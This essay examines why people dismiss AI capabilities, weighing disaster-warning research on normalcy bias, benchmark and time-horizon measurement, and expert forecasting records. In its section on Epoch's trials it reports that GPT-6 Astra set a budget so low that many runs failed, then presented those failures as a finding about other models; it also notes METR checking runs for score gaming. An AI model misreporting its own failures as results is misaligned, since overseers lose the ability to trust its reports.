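# Why people dismiss AI capabilities, and what dismissal does to preparedness for advanced AI

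## What counts as dismissing an AI capability?

Capability dismissal is judging that artificial intelligence (AI) cannot do something, or will not do it soon, when the evidence available at the time shows that it can or probably will. The systems involved are mostly large language models, which are programs that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train on vast amounts of text and, increasingly, on tasks with checkable answers. A chatbot is a language model that replies to messages. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps using tools, such as a web browser or a computer terminal. Both have improved so quickly that an opinion based on one year's models can be badly wrong about the next year's. Many people, including experts, have underestimated what AI would go on to do.

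Disaster researchers use the term normalcy bias for the tendency to interpret signs of danger as compatible with ordinary life. The term applies to AI only when someone's belief about AI was wrong given the evidence available at the time, and much of the public argument about AI is not about beliefs of this kind.

### Four claims that people run together

A person who says "AI is overhyped" may mean that it cannot do what its makers advertise, that progress is slowing, that few businesses will find a use for it, or that its dangers are imaginary. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and people often accept one and reject another.

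Take present capability and the speed of improvement. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls what AI can do today impressive and argues that it is improving far more slowly than influential forecasts assume. (He also thinks that the usual tests overstate the present level, so he is not a pure case.)

AI can also improve without quickly coming into wide use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor grant that AI has made noteworthy progress, but they expect its spread into everyday use, which economists call diffusion, to take decades, as it did for electricity and personal computers. In *VET*, Morris (2026) cites their essay "AI as Normal Technology" and adds the example of driverless taxis, which have better safety records than human drivers but have rolled out much more slowly than people first predicted.

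The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, another of Morris's examples, expects powerful AI to arrive quickly and be used everywhere, and thinks the result will be good. By contrast, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in their book *The AI Con* that AI works badly but still does harm because institutions adopt it anyway. So whether someone fears AI is a poor guide to how capable they think it is.

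### The definition, tried on three cases

Capability dismissal concerns only what AI can do now or will soon be able to do. Someone who expects slow adoption or thinks the risks are small may be mistaken, but is not dismissing a capability.

Dismissal is narrower than underestimation, which covers any belief or forecast that turned out too low, whatever the reason. A judgement counts as dismissal if it was already out of line with the evidence available when the person made it. Available evidence has to be published and findable by an outsider who looks, since nobody can fairly be blamed for ignoring results that a company keeps to itself.

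Someone who tried a weak chatbot in 2024 and saw it invent facts might have concluded that AI was useless for serious work. That was a fair judgment of that chatbot. Repeating it in late 2026 without checking again is dismissal, though an innocent kind, since the person is out of date and need not be resisting anything. Products can make this mistake easy. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison pointed out on his weblog that ChatGPT's voice mode still ran on a much older and weaker model than users would assume. When asked, it gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff. A person could therefore use a current app with no reason to suspect that the AI in it was two years old.

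An expert who gives low odds for stated reasons is not dismissing a capability. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, said in an interview that agents able to work like an employee or an intern were about a decade away, because current agents could not use a computer well enough and did not retain what people told them. He had also tried the leading coding agents on a project of his own and found them unhelpful. By February 2026, as Willison records, Karpathy was writing that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He had tested the tools, said what was missing and revised his view of coding within about four months. If employee-like agents arrive much sooner than he predicted, he will have underestimated them without dismissing them. Events that a good forecaster puts at 10% should happen one time in ten, so a single surprise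 proves little, and only a long record of forecasts can show a consistent bias.

The hardest case to classify is a person who redefines the task after seeing a result. "It passed the exam, but exams don't measure understanding" may be an evasion or a sound point about exams. Two useful checks are whether the person stated the new criterion before the result came in and whether they concede that the AI met the old one. François Chollet, an AI researcher sceptical of the field's claims, designed a puzzle test called ARC-AGI to resist the pattern-matching at which language models excel. When an OpenAI model scored 75.7%, above the human figure of 64.2%, he did not disown the test. CFG's *Beyond the AI hype* quotes him as saying "I need to switch my worldview about what AI can do". In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI as good as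 most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, before judging that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" there.

Changing a test of AI can be honest. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) removed a basic chart-making task from their trial of AI on real office work because a model could now do it acceptably in one try most of the time. They disclosed this, and their employer, the research group Epoch AI, now partly automates that step. They would have been dismissing the capability if they had dropped the task without saying so and kept reporting that AI fails the remaining tasks.

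### How researchers measure capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Benchmarks let researchers compare models, but they are a poor guide to what a model can do in an office. Hong and colleagues explain why: designers often calibrate benchmarks against earlier AI rather than people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to score well on them.

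Some benchmarks are also badly made. Epoch reviewed eight in one round and, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, verified one, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four. Averages can hide differences between subjects. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's combined index, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee splits the index by subject and shows that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed in software engineering, 164 to 167.

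The time horizon is an attempt at a more meaningful unit. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays professionals to do most of its tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as a task's length. It then runs the AI on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve:

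ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b ln t

Here p is the AI's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and a and b are numbers fitted for each model. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is e^(a/b). At p = 0.8 the left side is ln 4, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/b). If the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, b is small and the 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon.

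People misread the figure in several ways. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the AI works, and the AI is usually several times faster. The even odds apply across tasks of that length, not to each one. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who does not know the project.

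In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. In May it added a notice that its task suite could not give reliable time horizons above 16 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

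An ordinary user sees little of this. Before scoring a model, METR's staff choose the software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and adjust the set-up on practice tasks to remove spurious failures. They run every task six times, check whether the model had enough computing budget, and look for runs where it gamed the scoring. This takes at least one to two weeks. The user types a question once into whichever model the app supplies, and usually asks about something other than code.

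A model's ability varies by subject partly because of how companies train it. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever succeeded. This works best where a computer can check the result, as with code and mathematics. Karpathy, in a post that Willison quotes, adds that companies concentrate on these fields because business customers pay for them. A programmer and a person who wants help with a wedding speech can therefore form very different views of the same product, each based on honest experience.

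The specialists' score can also overstate what an AI can do. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they performed substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when an algorithm graded it.

### What AI can do in late 2026

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern," a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Figures OpenAI released in November show how uneven such systems are. Agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running a finished model), according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

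Naam derives a much more pessimistic number from the same company's data. He reconstructs an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours from benchmark scores and finds it 133 times longer than OpenAI's estimate for its own internal work, which would be about 12 minutes. This is compatible with agents finishing nearly half of their multi-hour tasks if the curve is shallow. With b near 0.6, an 80% horizon of 12 minutes corresponds to a 50% horizon of about two hours. This rough calculation assumes that both figures come from similar tasks, but it shows how a believer and a doubter can both cite correct numbers.

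Researchers keep finding a gap between how well AI models do on checkable work and how well they do on work that needs judgement. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and called it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable answers, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

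At Epoch, the leading models met 65% of the requirements that Hong and colleagues would apply to an employee's work, but every task still had to be sent back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models under test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models and found that none met the employee standard either.

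The strongest evidence on how fast AI capabilities are advancing is partly secret. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR studied internal data at Anthropic and concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Withholding judgement on the doubling for that reason does not count as dismissal.

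Other doubts are no longer excusable. By June 2026, Morris could already cite AI solutions to long-standing problems in mathematics, and an Anthropic model that the company held back because it had found so many critical security flaws in software. Anyone who says in December 2026 that AI cannot write working programs or contribute to mathematical research is dismissing its capabilities, but it is a fair reading of the tests to say that AI cannot yet take over a research job unsupervised.

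### Morris's VET framework

Meredith Ringel Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, published the VET framework in June 2026. It sorts what people say about AI by valence (how good or bad they think AI is), effectiveness (how well they think it works) and trajectory (how fast they expect it to change). Morris combines the three to describe four narratives she finds common in the United States. Her main example of the doom narrative is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity.

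| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Positive | Strong | Fast | Andreessen |
| Doom | Negative | Strong | Fast | Yudkowsky and Soares |
| Denial | Negative | Weak | Slow | Bender and Hanna |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow | Narayanan and Kapoor |

The scheme shows that doom and denial rest on opposite beliefs about whether AI works, though both sound hostile to it. It also has a separate category for people who find AI moderately useful and expect it to change society slowly. Morris argues that older classifications would have labeled these people "balanced" without examining their assumption that change will be slow.

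However, trajectory combines the speeds of technical progress, adoption and impact, so someone who expects rapid technical progress but slow adoption has no single place on it. This affects Morris's argument against normalcy. The mathematical results and security flaws she cites are evidence about technical progress, but Narayanan and Kapoor's case rests largely on adoption. The layoffs and the slowdown in junior hiring at software companies, which she also cites, bear on their case more directly.

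The four labels describe texts better than people, because one person can fit more than one label. Morris uses essays by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, as examples of hype, but also lists both men among the signatories of a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The framework also cannot establish that a particular sceptic is dismissing a capability. Morris applies the contested term "denial" to Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology who argues that the present technical approach will never succeed and that systems with explicit knowledge and logic would do better. Marcus gives reasons for his position. Whether any one of his predictions was a dismissal depends on what he said AI would fail to do and what it had already done by then.

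## How do people respond to disaster warnings, and is normalcy bias real?

People who receive a disaster warning usually doubt it at first and check it with somebody else before they act. Researchers have found this in floods, hurricanes and high-rise evacuations. It is less certain that this behavior should be called normalcy bias, because a bias is an error and many of the people who doubted a warning had good reason to. Anyone who attributes complacency about AI to normalcy bias relies on both the finding that people respond this way and the claim that the response is an error, and the finding is much better supported.

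### From civil defence to the Denver flood

Disaster research grew in the early Cold War, when governments wanted to know how civilians would behave under atomic attack. In *Individual Reactions to Community Disaster* (1951), the psychiatrist J. S. Tyhurst divided people's reactions into overlapping phases of impact, recoil and aftermath. Later writers added two earlier phases, threat and warning. *Psychological Consequences of Disaster* (Thompson, 1986) describes some strange behavior in the warning phase: few people evacuated before the tsunami that struck Hawaii in May 1960, and crowds on the banks of the Rio Grande cheered the rising floodwater.

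A flood in Denver, Colorado, gave researchers better evidence than anecdotes. On 16 June 1965 floodwater came down a tributary of the South Platte River, which had not had a major flood for a century. At 5:30 p.m. police cars drove through the suburbs announcing that a 20-foot wave was approaching and that residents had 5 to 15 minutes to leave, though the water did not arrive until 8:15. One woman strolled up to a police car and asked, "What theater is it at?" because she thought the warning was a publicity stunt.

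The sociologist Thomas Drabek and his colleagues interviewed a random sample of 278 of the roughly 3,700 families who had left their homes. Drabek and Boggs (1968), in *Families in Disaster*, reported marked disbelief at first, whatever the source of the warning. A later paper from the same interviews, which Thompson summarises, found that the source mattered a good deal. About 60% of people were sceptical when the advice to leave came from the mass media or from friends and relatives, against 22% when it came from the authorities. The wording mattered too:

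| What the message said | Carried on as normal | Tried to confirm it | Evacuated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some areas are flooding or evacuating | 36% | 38% | 26% |
| The river is rising | 38% | 33% | 29% |
| Flood water is coming down the Platte | 29% | 25% | 46% |
| Evacuate | 22% | 18% | 60% |

Families did not receive these messages at random. Those who heard "evacuate" may have lived nearer the river, or heard it from a policeman, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. But people were clearly responding to what they heard. The sample also omits anyone who refused to go, since every family in it eventually left, including those who at first disbelieved the warning.

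In a 1986 survey of the field, Drabek stated as a rule that people first respond to a disaster warning with disbelief. In 1994 the psychologists Haim Omer and Nahman Alon used the term "normalcy bias" for underestimating the probability or extent of the disruption to come. They paired it with "abnormalcy bias", which is underestimating how well victims will cope. Normalcy bias became a popular term, but abnormalcy bias, which describes a mistake that officials make about the public, is now much less familiar.

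### Where the 80% figure comes from

Popular accounts often state that about 80% of people show normalcy bias in a disaster. That number does not come from any survey of people who had received a warning.

Its usual citation is Gizmodo's *The frozen calm of normalcy bias*, a popular-science article that actually puts the figure at about 70%. The article names no study for this, but lists Time magazine among its sources. The Time article, Ripley's *How to Get Out Alive* (2005), contains two possible origins for the number. One is a finding that at least 70% of World Trade Center survivors spoke with other people before trying to leave. The other is a rough division of people in disasters: 10% to 15% act quickly and calmly, another 15% or less lose control, and the rest do very little. Gizmodo repeats most of this division, so the division is the more likely origin.

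Ripley took the phrase "stunned and bewildered" for the passive majority from the psychologist John Leach. An extract from Ben Sherwood's book *The Survivors Club*, printed in The Week as *They lived to tell the tale*, credits Leach with a "Theory of 10-80-10", which is plausibly how 70% became 80%. The online encyclopedia entry *Normalcy bias* still had no percentage in about 2014. Leach's own article, *Why people ‘freeze’ in an emergency* (2004), drew on witness testimony, survivor debriefings and official inquiries into shipwrecks and air accidents. In its abstract, Leach reports that witnesses frequently mention freezing, but gives no percentage.

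The proportions are much older. According to *Military Psychiatry and Disasters* (Jones, Harris and colleagues), Tyhurst's split was 12% to 25% of people behaving effectively, 60% to 75% dazed, and 10% to 25% highly agitated. Leach's *Psychological Responses to a Disaster* (1994) uses a similar sequence of phases. The 10-80-10 split may therefore be a rounded version of Tyhurst's numbers, but the similarity doesn't prove it.

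All of these figures describe people in the middle of a catastrophe, such as passengers in a burning aircraft, and don't measure how many people disbelieve a warning. Even as a measure of shock, 80% looks too high for disasters in general. *The Family and Community Context of Individual Reactions to Disaster* (Dynes and Quarantelli, 1973) cites a study that used a probability sample, which fairly represented the people in a stricken area. At most 14% may have shown the early stages of this dazed state.

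### The steps between a warning and a decision

*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) breaks the response to a warning into steps, any of which can go wrong. The model is based on studies of floods, hurricanes, earthquakes, volcanic eruptions, and chemical and nuclear emergencies.

The process starts with an environmental cue (such as the roar of a tornado), a social cue (such as neighbours packing their car), or a warning. Hazards differ greatly in how clear their environmental cues are. A funnel cloud is unmistakable, but people easily misread the sea drawing back before a tsunami, and radiation gives no cue.

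The person then has to receive the information, pay attention to it and understand it. When a tornado approached Saragosa, Texas, an English-language radio station broadcast warnings. Some residents missed them because they listened to Spanish-language stations, not because they were in denial.

The information people take in shapes their beliefs about the threat, the available protective actions, and the authorities, experts and neighbours involved. People then work through five questions.

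| Stage | Question | What can hold a person up |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Is the threat real? | A habit of seeing one's surroundings as normal despite evidence that they are not |
| Risk assessment | Will it harm me? | Expecting the harm to fall elsewhere, or not knowing where the danger zone ends |
| Protective action search | What could I do? | Incomplete advice, such as a notice to boil drinking water that does not mention ice or toothbrushing |
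| Protective action assessment | Which option is best? | The costs of each option, compared with carrying on as usual |
| Implementation | Must I do it now? | Reluctance to disrupt ordinary life before the danger is close |

Normalcy bias belongs in the first row and perhaps the second. Someone who fully believes a warning can still fail at the later stages, or firmly decide to leave but lack a car or a safe route, or have a child on the other side of town.

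Anyone who cannot answer one of the questions with a clear yes or no is likely to look for more information. They work out what they need to know, where they could find it and whether they need it immediately, then return to the question with what they have learned. A vague warning prolongs this process, and some people are still looking for information when the disaster arrives. But an order from a highly trusted or powerful source can get people to leave immediately, even if it gives no explanation.

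Lindell and Perry conclude from this literature that people respond inappropriately in disasters more often because of poor information than because of defective thinking. They also find that believing in a risk is usually important but sometimes matters less than what people think of the precautions against it. In studies of earthquake preparation, for example, people were more likely to take precautions they thought would protect them or be useful for other purposes.

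The model is more useful as a checklist than for predicting behaviour. It allows people to skip or repeat stages, so almost no individual's behaviour could contradict it. Its developers concede that, despite all this research, what motivates people to protect themselves is still not entirely clear.

### Milling

Disaster researchers use the term "milling" for the time people spend checking and talking before they act. Ripley cites a 2001 study by Drabek in which most people officials had told to leave before a hurricane or flood consulted four or more sources first. People mainly consult others they know. Dynes and Quarantelli report that in the Denver flood, two-thirds of the families who first heard the news on radio or television heard it with other family members present, and only 9% of households tried to check with officials.

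Some of the best-known evidence comes from the attack on the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, drew on interviews with nearly 900 survivors. Ripley reports that they waited six minutes on average before heading downstairs, and some waited half an hour. About 1,000 people shut down their computers before leaving. Elia Zedeño, who worked on the 73rd floor of the first tower, felt the building lurch and wanted somebody to shout that everything was fine, but a colleague shouted at her to get out. She picked up her purse and a book, walked in circles looking for other things to take, and then left.

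Zedeño's account is about as close to normalcy bias as testimony gets, because she was hoping for one particular answer. The six-minute average is much harder to interpret, because some people were helping colleagues, some were disabled, and many in the second tower were following instructions to stay. Fewer than half of the survivors had ever been inside the stairwells. The 70% who talked to a colleague before leaving were not necessarily all in disbelief, since some may have been agreeing on a route. Interviewers could speak only to survivors, so they could not ask why at least 135 people who seem to have had both time and an open staircase did not get out.

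The harm milling does depends on how much time people have. When two jumbo jets collided at Tenerife in 1977, passengers on one of them had at least 60 seconds to escape before fire engulfed it, and 326 of the 396 people on board died. In Denver, the police gave people 5 to 15 minutes to leave, but the flood took nearly three hours to arrive. A family that spent half an hour telephoning relatives lost nothing and was probably surer of its decision. According to Lindell and Perry, successful confirmation always delays people but can increase the number who eventually comply.

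Milling also keeps groups together. Of the Denver families who were together when the warning came, 92% left together. But people can also copy the inaction of those around them. In a well-known experiment, students were slow to report smoke filling a room when the people sitting with them did not react.

### What people learn when the disaster does not come

For most people, most encounters with danger have ended without harm. How they interpret those encounters affects how they respond to the next warning.

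Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin tested this with near misses, events that could easily have ended in disaster but by luck did not. In experiments published in 2011, they gave people a hypothetical decision about a hurricane or flood and told some of them about earlier storms that had done no damage. Those who were told about the earlier storms were less likely to buy flood insurance. The effect appeared both among the public and among people with a specific interest in risk and natural disasters. A second study, on evacuating before a hurricane, varied the stated probability of damage, and the near-miss information still had a strong effect.

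This is good evidence of an error because participants were told the probability. In real life, a household that comes through three hurricanes undamaged may have learned that its house stands on high ground, and it would be right to worry less. But someone who already knows the odds, and knows that earlier escapes were luck, has learned nothing from them and should not change the decision. The main weakness is that the choices were hypothetical. Participants may also have trusted the experience in the story over a researcher's percentage, which is a reasonable habit in general.

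The same researchers found in 2012 that people's response to a near miss depends on how they see it. They took more risks after one they saw as a disaster that did not occur, but more precautions after one they saw as a disaster that almost happened.

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, and forecasters have long worried that this will lead people to ignore warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) looked for this effect by comparing casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado follows). After allowing for other differences between the storms, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

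Surveys have found more mixed results. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action, even though they didn't know accurately how often their local warnings were false. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states and found no link between the share of a county's warnings that were false and what residents did. Residents who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

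These results may conflict less than they seem to, because surveys measure what people remember or intend, while deaths reflect what they did. But areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways that the casualty study could not fully measure, such as how well local radar detects storms. False alarms could plausibly increase tornado deaths, possibly by a lot, but the evidence does not justify assuming that every unfulfilled warning makes the public complacent.

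When precautions prevent a disaster, people see little harm and can conclude that the precautions were unnecessary. This is called the preparedness paradox, and the standard example is the year 2000 computer problem. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many systems would have read 2000 as 1900. Businesses and governments spent years on repairs, which the Commerce Department estimated cost about $100 billion in the United States. Very little broke on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the warnings had been a false alarm.

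New Year's Day 2000 would have been quiet whether the repairs worked or the danger was never serious. Telling these apart requires looking at those who did not prepare. The economist John Quiggin argued that countries and small firms that had done little also had few problems, so much of the money was wasted. The usual reply is that latecomers benefited from software that others had already paid to fix. Some undetected faults did cause harm. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and 154 of them received wrong assessments of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. The paradox is therefore a reason not to treat the absence of disaster as proof of overreaction, but it does not prove that the precautions were worth their cost.

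### Telling a bias from a reasonable prior

Michael Lindell, one of the model's two authors, told Ripley that disbelief is "the most reasonable reaction" for people who have gone their whole lives without a disaster. Probability theory supports him up to a point. By Bayes' rule, a warning changes the odds of danger as follows:

odds after the warning = odds before it × (chance of such a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of such a warning if it is not)

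Milling, or seeking confirmation before acting, can be a sensible response to a warning. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a river floods badly once in a hundred years, that police always announce the flood, and that a mistaken or misunderstood announcement happens once in ten years. After an announcement, the odds of a flood are 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%, so a resident who thinks "this is probably a mistake" is correct. If a second, independent source then reports a flood, and such a report is 20 times as likely when there is a flood as when there isn't, the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of a flood.

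But a 9% chance of drowning is far too high to ignore when leaving takes one evening. In this example, it was reasonable to doubt the warning but not to stay home because of that doubt. Much writing on normalcy bias treats disbelief and inaction as the same thing, and researchers can't tell them apart if they record only whether people left.

Selection bias also makes the evidence hard to interpret. Researchers usually arrive after a disaster, so they mostly study warnings that turned out to be true. Everyone who doubted those warnings was wrong, and the samples leave out the many people who were right to ignore false alarms.

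Better evidence of a bias would come from how people handle new information. Someone whose initial estimate of the danger is low but reasonable should raise it a lot when strong evidence arrives, and should accept bad news as readily as good. A biased person would discount bad news, or keep asking only until somebody offered reassurance. Gizmodo claims that people mill to find reassurance, but gives no evidence for it. In Denver, specific messages and official sources persuaded far more people than vague ones did, as one would expect if people were weighing the evidence. But Thompson's summary gives some evidence of bias, since it reports an overwhelming tendency to interpret warnings as non-threatening first and look for clues afterwards.

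People's beliefs about their own risk are easier to check, because the members of a group cannot all be safer than the group's average. Thompson reports that even Denver residents who accepted that a flood was imminent thought it would miss their own house. Some could have been right, but when most people in a danger zone believe this, many must be wrong. This finding and the near-miss experiments are the best evidence here that normalcy bias is real, but neither comes close to showing that it accounts for most of the delay after a warning.

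Officials have often wrongly expected people to panic. Dynes and Quarantelli found panic flight so rare that they considered it an insignificant practical problem. More than half a million people left the coasts of Texas and Louisiana ahead of Hurricane Carla, but 55% of the population stayed despite four days of warning. Mawson (2005) argues that people who do flee are mostly moving towards familiar people and places. Jones and colleagues describe panic in fires and similar situations when people believe their way out is about to close, but they add that harmful reactions to an accurate warning are rare.

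Expecting people to panic is itself harmful. Mac McLean, who studied aircraft evacuations for the US Federal Aviation Administration, told Ripley that better safety briefings could save lives, but that airline representatives had repeatedly told him they did not want to scare passengers. Officials who soften a warning for the same reason make it vaguer, and people spend longest checking vague warnings.

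### How far the comparison with AI goes

*Normalcy bias*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many contributors write about catastrophic risks, extends the idea to human extinction. It argues that a society used to small hazards treats them as an upper limit on how bad things can get, which may well happen. But it defines the bias as refusing to plan for a disaster that has never happened before, so anyone who declines to prepare for an unprecedented event counts as biased, however weak the case for expecting it.

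Thompson faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when he used floods and earthquakes to predict how people would respond to nuclear war. He warned that no past disaster closely resembled nuclear war, partly because undamaged areas had always been able to send help. He also described people's attitudes to the threat of nuclear war, which may be a better guide to how people respond to AI than the behaviour of flood victims. In a 1982 Gallup poll, 72% of adults were worried about nuclear war and 38% thought it would happen, yet people rarely named it as their most pressing worry. How anxious they were was not consistently related to which weapons policies they favoured. Some saw no need to act because they thought war was so unlikely, while others were so certain it would happen that they thought nothing would help.

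The disaster findings that apply best to AI are those on hazards without a deadline. An earthquake forecast may give only a 67% chance of a damaging quake within 30 years. Lindell and Perry observe that people who receive such information tend to monitor the situation passively until the disaster strikes. Forecasts about AI are even vaguer, since experts disagree about what will happen as well as when. Conflicting advice, which prolongs milling in a flood, is normal in public debate about AI. And officials can tell people to go to high ground in a flood, whereas a person who accepts that AI will soon do much of their job may still have no idea what to do. Under the model, such a person would get stuck at the third question and would seem to an onlooker to be in denial.

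The research on freezing does not apply to warnings about advanced AI, because it concerns people with seconds to act. Tornado warnings have a long record, so a resident of Oklahoma can know roughly how much to trust the next one. No comparable record exists for warnings of an unprecedented change in technology, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm ratio to support either dismissing or believing them.

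With AI, unlike with a flood, power and danger are separate questions, and power is much easier to check. A Denver family could not see the flood until it was nearly upon them, but anyone with a computer can give a current AI model a task and look at the result. Prolonged doubt about what AI can already do is therefore harder to excuse as a search for confirmation, at least among people who have not tried a recent model. Trying a model does not settle how dangerous AI is, and a person may look for information on that question for years without being biased.

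## Have forecasters and experts underestimated AI progress?

Forecasters have usually underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics and programming, in one case apparently by decades. They have done better when predicting only a year ahead, and several famous predictions overestimated the pace of progress. Their record is easier to judge than the behaviour of flood victims because they wrote down numbers and dates in advance. Whether a low forecast amounts to dismissal depends on the evidence the forecaster had.

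### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict events about nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. Some were experts on one of these subjects, and the others were superforecasters, people with top records of accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. The institute called this the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament because it also wanted to see whether participants who disagreed could change each other's minds, which they mostly could not.

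By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four concerned well-known tests of AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
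| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Such forecasts are usually graded by the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident but wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters scored (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.955 and the experts scored (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.835. For comparison, the forecasting website Metaculus reported a score of 0.207 across its yes-or-no questions about AI.

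Both groups scored terribly on the Olympiad question. Their scores look more alike than their forecasts were, since the experts had given the medal nearly four times the probability that the other group had. But a single surprise proves little, even when the forecast probability was only 2.3%.

The same people expected too much of climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median prediction was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had predicted 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

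The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters about AI but less accurate about climate technology. The simplest explanation is that superforecasters expect less change than experts do in any field. If so, their low forecasts for AI are not evidence that they doubt AI in particular.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and that both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical individual forecaster was less accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but still no more accurate than the trend rule.

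The tournament doesn't quite show that people should simply have extended the trend for AI. The institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely disasters, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change can hardly have predicted a leap in AI test scores, so its good average must come mostly from questions on other subjects. Much of the trend rule's average may come from those questions too.

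Accuracy on these questions also had no clear relation to how dangerous participants thought AI or anything else would be by 2100. The results therefore give some evidence about who underestimated AI's abilities, but little about whose fears are right.

### The expert panel's forecasts

In June 2025 the institute began surveying a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, about once a month. Its 339 experts include heavily cited computer scientists, prominent economists, staff of leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

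In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is a member of the panel, compares some of its forecasts with later results. He concludes that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies underestimated recent progress. Most of the forecasts he uses match those in the institute's own publications.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
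|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 (experts) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 (experts) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
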